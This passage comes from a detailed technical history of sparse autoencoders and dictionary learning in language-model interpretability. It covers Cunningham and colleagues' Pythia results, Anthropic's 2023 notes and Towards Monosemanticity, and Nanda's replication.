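The group also examined single features by hand. Feature 556 activates almost entirely on apostrophes, with weaker activations on similar tokens such as other punctuation. To test its effect, they lowered the activation vector along the feature's direction just until the feature switched off. The model's score for "s" as the next token fell the most, which makes sense for words like "let's" and for possessives. The scores for about 12,000 other tokens also fell, nearly all by tiny amounts.

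For contrast, they plotted the residual stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes account for a large share of its strongest activations but only a small share of its weaker and mid-range ones, so the coordinate is polysemantic.

Feature 556 is not the dictionary's only apostrophe feature. Others respond to the apostrophe in "I'll" or "don't", or after an "O" as in "O'Brien". The group found feature 556 by running a sentence containing "don't" through the model and checking which features were most active on the apostrophe. The most active one mainly read from an outlier coordinate, one with unusually large values, and was not about apostrophes. The group therefore chose feature 556 from several candidates, so it shows that such features exist but not how common they are. Their plots also work only for features that respond to a few tokens. In their forum summary, *Sparse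 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, they mention features for broader contexts, such as medical or German text, to answer the worry that the method finds only token-level features.

To trace how features connect across layers, Cunningham and colleagues started from a feature in layer 5 that predicts a closing bracket. They took 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum, removed each layer 4 feature in turn, and recorded how much the target feature weakened. The features whose removal weakened it most became the next targets, and they repeated the procedure down through the layers. The result is a tree of features that contribute to predicting a closing bracket, including features for dates, acronyms and phrases inside brackets.

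This goes beyond the forum posts and the work of Yun and colleagues because it links features by cause and effect. It is still a single tree with handwritten labels, and removing one feature at a time can miss cases where either of two features would be enough. The group also tried to find connections directly from the model's weights, by passing a layer 4 feature through the next MLP and looking for a similar direction in layer 5, but got no meaningful results.

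### What the dictionaries missed

When the group replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means that the next token is as hard to guess as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens, so the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from 4% to 2.5%. The dictionary left out much of what the model uses, even at a single layer of a small model. A dictionary with gaps that large could not support the safety guarantee that the group hoped for in their conclusion.

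They proposed training autoencoders to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. In the forum summary, they reported preliminary results from doing this at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, where perplexity rose by only 2.6 with about 60 features active per token. Under the heading "Did We Find All the Features?" they answered "No". They wrote that better training might eliminate the remaining error, or that some features might not be directions, in which case superposition would explain only part of what a model represents. They also warned that a perfect reconstruction would not prove that each feature is monosemantic. If each additional thousand features only halved the remaining error, they added, no finite dictionary would be complete.

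## Anthropic's search for a method before October 2023

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's interpretability team explored all three approaches the paper had proposed, including trying to build models without superposition. By October 2023, when Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team had given up on that approach and on standard dictionary learning methods, and had settled on sparse autoencoders. Much of the record of the intervening year consists of short notes, which the team asked readers to treat like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

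### Neurons that fire alone

The researchers expected that they could train a model without superposition if they accepted a higher loss. Such a model might have been too weak for practical use, but each neuron would have represented one feature, which seemed the cleanest starting point for analysis.

Earlier results were mixed. Elhage and others had designed SoLU, an activation function that encourages features to line up with neurons. It made more neurons interpretable but appeared to make some others harder to interpret. Adam Jermyn and others had trained small networks on a compressed sensing task and found solutions with equal loss, some strongly polysemantic and some strongly monosemantic. This suggested that researchers could steer training towards monosemantic solutions without increasing the loss, but work on more realistic tasks indicated that the equal loss was specific to the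 original task.

The team trained models to keep most of their neurons inactive, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. This rules out superposition within the layer, because no combination of neurons can represent a feature. Brian Chen, who ran the experiments, found that the neurons were still polysemantic.

He also produced a toy example that explains why. In it, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and it determines the next token, which has the same letter. Language models train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

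If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts token A with certainty when the neuron is on. When it is off, three tokens are equally likely and the loss is ln 3. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens are equally likely whether it is on or off. The average losses are

fires on A only: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires on A or B: ½ × ln 2 + ½ × ln 2 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron achieves a lower loss because it gives the model more information. With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4, about 1.39. An on-off signal reduces the loss most when it is on half the time, and a neuron for A alone is on only a quarter of the time. The gap widens as features become rarer. With a hundred equally common features, a neuron for one of them lowers the loss by about 0.06, while a neuron that fires for fifty of them lowers it by 0.69.

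The example depends on a shortage of neurons, since a model with four neurons could give each feature its own and reach a loss of zero. The superposition hypothesis assumes a similar shortage, with language having more features than a model has neurons. Bricken and colleagues argued that the same reasoning applies to a large network in which one neuron fires at a time, considering only the inputs on which a given neuron fires. They concluded that training on cross-entropy generally favors representing many features ambiguously over representing a few cleanly.

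This result depends on the cross-entropy loss. If we score the same toy model by squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, the two neurons tie. The neuron for A gives no error a quarter of the time and (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3 otherwise, an average of 1/2. The neuron for A and B gives (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 every time. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues thought that the dictionary could avoid the problem that had made the sparse models fail. A tie offers limited protection, though, because the L1 penalty can favour mixtures when features often occur together, as in the Conjecture team's √2 example.

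### Neurons with several meanings at different strengths

Real neurons are not limited to on and off, but the toy example still seems relevant to them. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a set of notes from January 2024, Chen and Chris Olah described two ways in which the pressure towards clean neurons had failed in trained models.

In a one-layer model trained for sparse activations, Anthropic researchers found a neuron that responded mainly to three unrelated things: "it" followed by "'s", "and" followed by a slash, and "many of" or "some of". No other neuron was active to tell the cases apart, so the training had not removed the ambiguity. The model still made sensible predictions for each case because it resolved the ambiguity outside the layer, by combining the neuron's output with the residual stream, which also carries information about the current token.

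To prevent this, they trained a model whose MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it, which severely damaged its performance. One of the model's neurons fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", again with no other neuron active. The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the neuron fired weakly and "acy" when it fired strongly.

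A neuron can carry several meanings in this way because a model turns its activation into a score for each possible token, and the token with the highest score gets the highest probability. Chen and Olah gave an example in which one neuron with activation x represents A, B or C, using the scores x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

| Activation x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
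| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

A different output has the highest score at each activation level, and multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the model almost certain of that output. This is worse for interpretability than superposition, because the same direction means different things at different strengths.

Bricken and colleagues called the whole approach "fundamentally non-viable". The published evidence for such a strong claim is thin. It consists of a toy calculation and a few example neurons from very small models, with no count of how many neurons remained mixed. But it is enough to show that the approach can't serve its original purpose, because neurons aren't a reliable way to list every feature in a model if training favors neurons that mix features.

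### Handwritten digits

The team first tried dictionary learning on networks that classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because it expected this to be easier than language. In a network with no hidden layer, researchers can read off which pixels count for or against each digit. According to the January 2024 notes, nobody had a good account of how a network with even one hidden layer works.

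The team trained networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons and applied several dictionary learning algorithms to their activations, with many settings. The features often looked interpretable. Each tended to correspond to one digit, and a digit often had several features for slightly different ways of drawing it. The researchers never found features for parts of digits, such as loops or edges.

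A network could plausibly store these templates in superposition. Without a hidden layer, it has to use one general template per digit, so a hidden layer might help by storing more templates. Each image shows only one digit, so the templates are rarely active at the same time and can share neurons with little interference.

The features might also be clusters of similar images, with no special role in the network. The researchers had hoped to find an "elbow", a point beyond which adding features or allowing more of them to be active would reduce the reconstruction error only slightly, but they didn't find one. To get a low error, they needed either many active features per image or a dictionary about as large as the dataset, and a dictionary that large could store the images one by one.

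The Anthropic team considered the features' effect on the output the best evidence that the features were real, since a feature for 0 raised the network's score for 0. But a cluster would probably pass the same test, because if a network classifies a group of zeros correctly, their average activation will also favour 0. The team found MNIST harder than expected and moved on to language models.

### The simplest factorization

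On 24 May 2023, Anthropic posted *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which included three notes on dictionary learning. On the same day, in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah described resolving superposition as the team's present focus. The team reported that its experiments on real models had sometimes been interesting but were inconclusive. In some cases the sparse features suggested simple explanations, but the researchers were not persuaded that these were the "fundamental truth" about a model rather than a convenient lens that showed some features and hid others. They were building the infrastructure for a large, systematic study, which would either find superposition in real models or be strong evidence against the approach.

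One obstacle was that dictionary learning requires the researcher to choose the number of features. Choosing too few leaves some features out, and choosing too many may split a real feature into several. Conjecture's team had proposed heuristics for this, such as counting dead neurons. Bricken, Olah and four colleagues suggested that the right dictionary is the one that gives the simplest description of the activations. This would also provide a definition of "feature", which the field lacked.

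Anthropic's researchers wrote the activations as a product A = SD, where D is the dictionary and S contains the sparse weights. To measure simplicity, they sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins and added up how surprising each entry was under that distribution. They called this sum the total information. An entry in a common bin, such as the one for zero, adds little to it, and an unusual value adds more.

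Suppose there are four features and each token has exactly one of them, always with strength 1. If the dictionary contains the four true directions, each weight is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Encoding the weights takes 0.81 bits each, or about 3.2 bits per token. A dictionary of eight that contains every direction twice and uses the copies equally often reconstructs the activations no better. Each weight is then 1 an eighth of the time and takes 0.54 bits, so the eight weights take about 4.3 bits per token. The dictionary itself is also twice as long. A dictionary of three would have to leave out the fourth feature or build it from the others, which would raise either the error or the number of active weights.

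The team tested the measure on synthetic data made by randomly projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. They used an iterative algorithm rather than an autoencoder, alternating between finding sparse weights for a fixed dictionary and improving the dictionary. When they plotted reconstruction error against total information, the solutions "bounced" at the true number of features, meaning that dictionaries of that size offered the best combinations of low error and low information. The MMCS, Conjecture's score for the match with the true features, was also highest there. The team wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist.

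By October the measure had failed on real activations, because total information did not generally track how interpretable or sparse the features were. A run with hundreds of active features per token and a low error could need less information than a run with far fewer active features and a higher error, so the measure could favour the dictionary that was harder to interpret. The failure resembles the missing elbow in the MNIST work and the smooth trade-off that Cunningham and colleagues found in Pythia. Either real activations have no single correct number of features, or none of these methods can detect it. Bricken and colleagues instead used several rough guides, including looking at the features.

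The bounce helped shape the autoencoder. On toy problems, an autoencoder failed to produce the bounce until the team added a learned bias, which it subtracted from the input and added back to the output. Conjecture's version lacked this bias. Without it, an autoencoder has to use hidden units to represent any constant offset in the activations, which incurs an L1 penalty on every token. Bricken and colleagues credited the idea to observations by Marius Hobbhahn. The May notes had singled out his posts for a related finding, that some of his toy models shifted their data points to avoid the ReLU's cut-off at zero.

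### Why a weaker method might be better

In "Dictionary Learning Worries", another of the May notes, Tom Henighan and Olah called dictionary learning the team's "top contender". They worried, however, that the standard methods solve a slightly different problem from the one that matters for interpretability. This was a reason to use the kind of sparse autoencoder that Conjecture had used, but Henighan and Olah had found autoencoders "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters". As of 24 May, they were still looking for a method that would find only true features, as they hoped an autoencoder would, and train as reliably as the older methods.

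One of the two reasons Bricken and colleagues gave for eventually choosing sparse autoencoders was scale. An autoencoder can train on billions of activations, and they thought a dictionary for a model trained on a large and varied body of text would need that much data. This reason held up well. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used the same method to extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model.

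Their other reason was that iterative methods might be "too strong". A transformer cannot run hundreds of rounds of search to find features in its own activations, nor can it solve the exact problem, which is NP-hard. A strong enough algorithm might therefore recover features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the model cannot use. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be able to detect roughly what an MLP layer can. By this argument, the half-strength answer from a single pass in the three-direction example may be closer to what the model can use than the exact answer from a search.

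The possibility that a very powerful method could find features the model itself can't read is a good reason to distrust such methods, but a weaker reason to trust autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues raised it as a concern and did not demonstrate it. Autoencoders resemble the model in the form of their computation but not in its size, since the largest one they trained was 256 times as wide as the layer. The model also may not use every feature it could read. Interpretability isn't enough to show that it does, because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found interpretable features in untrained networks too.

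### From May to October

The next set of notes, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), contains no progress report on dictionary learning, but two of its three notes concern the hypothesis behind the method. One revisits a toy model whose behaviour on medium-sized datasets had looked like a possible counterexample to the idea that features are directions. The researchers found that poor training had caused the odd behaviour, and that linear features in superposition could explain the model.

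The other note weakened a result from May. The team had trained small attention models to complete patterns in which the next token depends on both the current token and an earlier one. When there were more such patterns than attention heads, the models appeared to spread each pattern over several heads, much as features overlap across neurons. By July, the team had found a simple algorithm that lets two heads handle a large number of these patterns with no loss, and it was no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word. Neither note explains how the team overcame the fragility of autoencoders, and the public record doesn't cover this until 4 October, when Bricken and colleagues published their training recipe.

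According to their paper's statement of contributions, Tristan Hume led an early version of the dictionary learning project and then handed it to Henighan. Many team members experimented with both traditional methods and autoencoders on toy problems and MNIST models. Trenton Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for sparse autoencoders", and he and Adly Templeton then did most of the work of making them train well. The paper also credits Sharkey and colleagues with concentrating on autoencoders while Anthropic was still treating them as one option among several.

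Bricken had studied sparse networks before he worked on language model features. His Harvard dissertation, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), collects that research and ends with *Towards Monosemanticity* as its last chapter. The chapter before it covers the denoising autoencoders that Conjecture's team tried in 2022. These networks developed hidden units that detect edges when trained on small colour photographs, like the patterns Olshausen and Field had found.

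The contributions statement doesn't date Bricken's advocacy. The team must have trained sparse autoencoders before 24 May 2023, since Henighan and Olah described the method's fragility that day. On 2 June, Cunningham and Smith mentioned that Bricken had replicated Conjecture's experiments. Neither document shows whether he had begun before Conjecture published its report in December 2022.

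## Anthropic's Towards Monosemanticity, October 2023

On 4 October 2023, weeks after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues published a much longer study of a much smaller model. Cunningham's group had compared average scores across many layers, while the Anthropic team studied a single layer and spent most of its effort on whether individual features were what they appeared to be and whether the model used them.

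### The model and the dictionaries

The transformer had one block, with a 128-dimensional residual stream and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Anthropic had earlier reverse engineered attention-only one-layer transformers, but that method fails with an MLP layer. Bricken and colleagues called a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer in some sense the simplest language model that they "profoundly don't understand".

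Using such a small model had practical advantages. It probably has fewer features than a large one, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover them. The team could also train the model on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, which they guessed would give cleaner features. Because the MLP layer is the last step before the output, a feature has an approximately linear effect on the score of each possible next token, and the team could calculate that effect directly. They acknowledged the drawback that a model this linear is more likely than a deep one to represent features as directions, though other groups' results on deeper models somewhat reassured them.

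Anthropic's team trained two such transformers, A and B, on the same data from different random starting weights. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each, with dictionaries ranging from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of the analysis concerns A/1, a dictionary of 4,096 features for transformer A. Of these, 168 never activated in 100 million tokens, and 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million. The team left out both groups, so their statements about the typical feature describe the other 3,636.

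### The training recipe

Bricken and colleagues used the plain autoencoder design, with a ReLU encoder, a linear decoder and an L1 penalty, and changed the training procedure to make it train well. They ranked their changes roughly by importance but did not test each one separately, because they had adopted them at different times and the changes interact. Their evidence for most of the changes is intuition and anecdote.

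The shared bias that had already helped on toy problems was at the top of the list. The team initialized it to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.

They also gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, where Cunningham and colleagues had tied them together. Take two similar features with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.8, 0.6). With tied weights, the hidden unit for d₁ reads 0.8 when only d₂ is active at strength 1. A bias of −0.8 would silence this false alarm, but it would also cut a real activation of d₁ from 1 to 0.2. An untied unit can use the encoder vector e = (1, −4/3) instead, which gives

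e·d₁ = 1 and e·d₂ = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

This vector is 53 degrees from d₁, on the side away from d₂. Bricken and colleagues found the same kind of tilt in their trained autoencoders, where features with similar decoder directions had encoder vectors that were further apart.

Dead neurons needed more elaborate treatment. The team revived them by a procedure they called resampling:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every hidden unit that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations.
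2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, and draw one input for each dead unit. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
4. Scale the chosen input to length one and make it the unit's dictionary direction.
5. Point the unit's encoder vector the same way, at a fifth of the average length of the living units' encoder vectors, and set its bias to zero.
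6. Clear the optimizer's stored statistics for every weight that has changed.

A dead unit restarts on the kind of input that the dictionary reconstructs worst. Its short encoder vector makes it fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the other units as little as possible. Resampling worked better than leaving dead units alone or giving them new random weights, but it still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training diverged if the team resampled too often.

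The team also trained on far more data than Cunningham and colleagues, who had used at most 50 million activations. It recorded activations from 40 million passages, took 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them so that each batch would mix many different texts. Training used just over 8 billion of these activations, in a million batches, with no repeats. So many might be necessary because some features are rare. A feature that is active on one token in a million appears about 8,000 times in 8 billion activations, but only 50 times in 50 million. The team reported that more data made the features sharper, but this was a subjective judgement.

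### A feature for Arabic script

To show that at least some features were real, Bricken and colleagues picked four that respond to text a program can recognize: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, and base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and two symbols. They said they had cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse.

For each one they built a score that estimates how much likelier a string of text is in the given context than in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule the score for Arabic is

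log(P(string | Arabic) / P(string)) = log(P(Arabic | string) / P(Arabic))

Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the tokens in the training data, so a string written entirely in it scores about ln(1/0.0013), or 6.6. A string containing any other character gets a tiny probability of being Arabic and a strongly negative score.

The Arabic feature is quite specific. Of the tokens that activate it, 81 percent are in Arabic script, over 600 times the share expected by chance. That figure rises from 25 percent when the feature is barely active to 98 percent when its activation is above 5. The team argued that strong activations matter most because they have proportionally larger effects on this model's output. That is true, but most of the doubt about whether the feature is monosemantic concerns its weak activations.

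The feature misses some Arabic, so it is less sensitive than it is specific. In one sample it stayed off at all five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic feature fired instead. When the model splits a character into two tokens, the feature also skips the first token, which another feature handles. Overall, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the score.

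| Feature | Correlation with the score | Correlation with closest feature in transformer B |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 may be due more to flaws in the score than in the feature. The program also scores strings of hexadecimal digits as base64, but the dictionary has a separate feature for those. For DNA, the feature was right in most of the cases where it disagreed with the score, such as sequences containing spaces.

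None of this shows that the transformer uses the feature, a question that Yun and colleagues had left open for BERT. Bricken and colleagues tested it in three ways. First, they multiplied the feature's direction through the output weights to get its effect on every possible next token, and the largest increases were for Arabic characters and pieces of them. Second, they removed the feature from the activations and ran the rest of the model, which made predictions of Arabic tokens worse and the prediction of a full stop better. Third, they gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", pinned the feature at the highest value they had observed, and reported that the model then wrote Arabic. The autoencoder never received information about the model's output during training, so the agreement between what triggers the feature and how it affects the output is good evidence that the model uses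 it.

The Arabic feature also does not correspond to any single neuron. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and it had just one such example. The feature's direction has weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity is most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A neuron can sensibly represent several languages because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

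### Ratings by a person and by Claude

Four hand-picked features out of thousands prove little about the rest. To judge the typical feature, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated a random sample without knowing which items were features and which were neurons. Looking only at a unit's strongest examples can make a polysemantic neuron look clean, so he rated examples from the whole range, which the team had divided into 11 equal intervals between zero and the unit's maximum. Each interval could earn up to 14 points:

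- up to 3 for his confidence in his interpretation of the unit
- up to 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the tokens it promotes fitted it, with a consolation point if the misfits had clearly smaller effects
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The gap is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the absolute scores are less reliable because they come from a single rater who helped write both the rubric and the paper.

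To evaluate larger samples, the team used Claude 2 in a variation on OpenAI's method. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature from 49 examples of its behaviour, then used the explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the actual activations. The examples again covered the feature's whole range, whereas Cunningham and colleagues had mixed strong activations with random text. Features scored well above neurons.

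One appendix weakens this result. The test examples contain far more activations than ordinary text does, and the principled correction is to weight each example by how often its kind occurs. With those weights, the scores depend almost entirely on random text, where most features are inactive, and many of the features' scores dropped to almost zero. The neurons' scores fell less. The team objected that this weighting heavily penalizes an explanation for a few false positives and rewards explanations of what a feature does not respond to.

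In the other automated test, Claude received a feature's explanation and 100 tokens, half of them random and half among those the feature promotes most, and had to decide which ones the feature would make more likely. Its accuracy averaged 74 percent for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Bricken and colleagues also ran these tests on a scrambled transformer, made by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix. Its features had a higher median score than the trained model's on the test of predicted activations. Many of the scrambled model's features respond to a single token, such as "span" or "file", which makes them trivial to explain. The trained model's features scored higher once the team excluded single-token features. They also scored higher in the human ratings and in the test of effects, where the scrambled model scored at chance. Bricken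 and colleagues warned of this problem in their 2023 appendix, and Heap and colleagues drew attention to it in larger models in 2025.

### How much of the layer the features explain

A dictionary of clean features might still leave out most of what the layer does. The team measured this by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and comparing the damage with that of removing the layer:

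share recovered = 1 − (L̂ − L)/(L₀ − L)

Here L is the intact model's loss, L̂ is the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is the loss with the layer's activations set to zero. A/1 recovers 79 percent, meaning that using its reconstruction raises the loss by 21 percent as much as setting the activations to zero does. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features and a low L1 coefficient, recovers 94.5 percent.

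Both figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Setting the layer to zero may do unusual damage, which would make any replacement look good, and in informal experiments the team reached similar percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. The last few percent are also likely to be the hardest to recover, because they probably depend on a long tail of rare features. The percentages also include the contribution of uninterpretable features. A stricter test would replace the activations with values predicted from the written explanations. The team estimated that simulating 100,000 features this way on one passage of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices.

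### Agreement between two models

If features belong to the data and the task, rather than to one run of training, transformers A and B should share them. For each feature in A/1, Bricken and colleagues looked in the matching dictionary for transformer B and found the feature whose activations on 41 million tokens were most strongly correlated with it. The median correlation was 0.72. The same search between the neurons of the two models gave 0.46. (The comparison slightly favours the features, since each could choose its partner from 4,096 candidates and each neuron from only 512.)

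Conjecture's method of matching features by angle would not work here, because two models can lay out the same features in different directions.

Features matched by activation fire in similar places but may still affect the model's output differently. The two Arabic features' output weights, which determine their effects on the possible next tokens, have a correlation of only 0.23. In an extreme case, a feature for "pone", an abbreviation that marks the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, has a match with an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative correlation in output weights. Both features strongly promote the full stop that comes next, and their other output weights are small and apparently arbitrary. *Towards Monosemanticity* attributes these smaller weights to interference from superposition. Matched features mostly agree when the comparison counts only their effects on tokens that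 actually came next in the text.

Towards Monosemanticity called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for, since the two models share an architecture and a dataset. It also reported some hints of a stronger version, including a feature for German text and several for title case that resembled ones Logan Smith had found in Pythia.

### Feature splitting

As dictionaries grew, features split into more specific ones, an effect the team called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, has one feature for base64. A/1 has three, and a dictionary with 16,384 features has many more.

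At first the team could not tell why there were three base64 features. One fires mostly on letters and another on digits, and they predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature does not predict more digits. If another digit followed, the tokenizer would have merged the two into one token, so the character after a lone digit must be something else. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it fired on the string "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. It responds to base64 that encodes readable text.

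Features in one dictionary can merge as well as split to form those in the next. A feature in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical writing and predicts "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". A larger dictionary has a version for machine learning, which predicts "dataset" and "classifier", and one for gravitation and field theory, which predicts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". One of the dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

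Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a model has an ideal set of features arranged in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of each cluster. If so, dictionary size would matter less than Conjecture's team and Anthropic, in its own May notes, had assumed. In their announcement, Bricken and colleagues compared the size to a "knob" that sets the resolution at which one views the model. The idea would also explain some odd features in small dictionaries that fire on every instance of one token, such as a word-initial "P", as coarse versions of many context-specific features.

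The combined features could instead be an artifact of the sparsity penalty. A model might represent "the" and "physics" as separate directions that are both active on "the" in a physics text. As in the Conjecture team's √2 example, one hidden unit for the combination incurs a smaller penalty than two for the parts, so a large enough dictionary would learn the combination even if the model keeps the parts separate. Anthropic's team acknowledged that the penalty might favor combined features too strongly. But they believed that the model really uses such features to some extent, because a dedicated feature can make more specific predictions than adding a general boost for words that follow "the" to a general boost for physics words.

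Later work found a more harmful form of splitting. In an example from *A is for Absorption* (2024), an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". It can reduce its sparsity penalty without losing accuracy by switching off the "starts with S" feature whenever the "short" feature is active. The general feature still appears to detect every word starting with S, but someone who relied on it would miss "short".

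The features also interact across successive tokens. A base64 feature makes further base64 tokens more likely, and those tokens activate the feature again. In the smallest dictionary, two features alternate to produce names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one firing on the words and the other on the underscores. Bricken and colleagues compared such loops to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. In one of the larger dictionaries, they found a chain of features that together seem to have memorized a phrase from a standard software licence.

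### No reliable measure of success

Bricken and colleagues described themselves as "wandering in the dark" in recognizing good features. The loss an autoencoder minimizes is a poor guide to feature quality, and the total information measure from May had failed on real data. They relied most on how often each feature fires, but also on reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and looking at the features themselves.

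When the team plotted how often each feature in a dictionary fires, many of the plots had two peaks. By the team's informal judgement, almost all the features in the more frequent group were interpretable, and hardly any in the other group were. They named the second group the ultralow density cluster and concluded that it was an artifact of training. In one dictionary, its features fire on about one token in ten million. The cluster makes up only 7 percent of A/1, but according to a later note from Anthropic, it makes up most of the features in very wide dictionaries. The 131,072 features of the largest dictionary therefore can't all be counted as findings, though the team did keep finding new and rarer interpretable features as dictionaries grew. They also suspected that the cluster might partly explain the two peaks Huben had seen when comparing dictionaries.

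The team also worried that training the autoencoder might take more compute than training the model. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have a million features, each with an encoder and a decoder vector of 10,000 numbers. That comes to 20 billion parameters for one layer.

### Nanda's replication

The team invited outside researchers who had seen its preliminary results to comment, and published their responses with the paper. One of these researchers, Neel Nanda, had trained his own autoencoder and described it in a longer post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*. He used a public one-layer model with 2,048 neurons, a slightly different activation function (GELU) and different training text. His dictionary had 16,384 features, and he trained it on 2 billion activations in about 12 hours on one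 graphics card.

He concluded that the core results seemed to replicate. The reconstruction recovered 92 percent of the layer's effect on the loss. Excluding very rare features, six of the first eight he looked at seemed interpretable, though he said he had not studied this rigorously. He also reported that replacing every activation with the average one recovers 25 percent. Measured from that baseline instead of from zero, the reconstruction recovers 89 percent.

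Nanda also released his autoencoders, his rough code and a tutorial. He found that about 92 percent of the features, again excluding the very rare ones, were spread over many neurons, while 4 percent depended mostly on one. This surprised him, because he had expected interpretable features to depend on only a few neurons. The encoder and decoder vectors of a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, which supports Anthropic's decision not to tie them. He also noted a flaw in his code, which removed the part of each update that pointed along a dictionary direction but did not reset the direction's length to one, so the lengths drifted.

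Nanda also suggested training the autoencoder on the MLP layer's output instead of its neurons. His model's MLP layer has 2,048 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the activations cannot affect the output. An autoencoder trained on the neurons therefore uses much of its capacity on details that the rest of the model never receives. The same applies to Anthropic's experiment, where 512 neurons write to a 128-dimensional residual stream.

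About 60 percent of the features in Nanda's dictionary fired only rarely. These rare features had decoder vectors that pointed in many different directions, but their encoder vectors were almost identical, and on one input 95 percent of them fired at once. A second autoencoder with a different random seed found the same shared direction, so Nanda guessed that it reflected something true about the transformer. When he forced a new autoencoder to avoid that direction, a new cluster formed around a different one. A commenter on the post suggested that the rare features were slowly dying. In this account, a unit's encoder updates only when it fires, so it changes more slowly as it nears death, and all the dying units would drift towards the direction that made them fire least.

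Templeton, Batson and Henighan gave a similar account in Anthropic's notes of February 2024. Some of the transformer's neurons are only ever weakly active, and after the autoencoder subtracts its shared bias, their values are nearly constant but not zero. If such a value is always about −0.2, a weight of 5 on it lowers the hidden unit by 1 on every token, as a bias of −1 would. The L1 penalty pushes a unit that has not found a useful direction to fire less, so the unit builds up weights on these neurons and loses its other weights. All such units therefore end up pointing the same way. The researchers checked some implications of this explanation on larger models and concluded that the cluster was simply a result of the L1 penalty killing features before they became useful.

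If they are right, the direction found with both seeds came from the autoencoder's design and training, combined with a few quiet neurons. That should weaken the argument from agreement between models, since training can produce consistent artifacts as well as consistent features. It doesn't refute the case for the Arabic feature, which also rests on the feature's effect on the output.

Sparse autoencoders remain in wide use. In June 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme called them a valuable tool, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) treats a public set of them, with automatic labels, as a tool practitioners would use. Doubts about them have also grown. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) noted a growing number of papers reporting problems. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the true features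 in synthetic data, and versions with partly random features scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on real activations.

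## Who built on whom

None of the three groups worked alone for long. A researcher who would join Anthropic a few weeks later commented on Conjecture's draft in December 2022, and four of the five people who wrote the September 2023 paper commented on Anthropic's draft before it came out in October. Dated documents can show that someone had read another person's work by a certain day, but they rarely show what the reader would have done without it, which is the harder part of the question for Anthropic.

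### Trenton Bricken before he joined Anthropic

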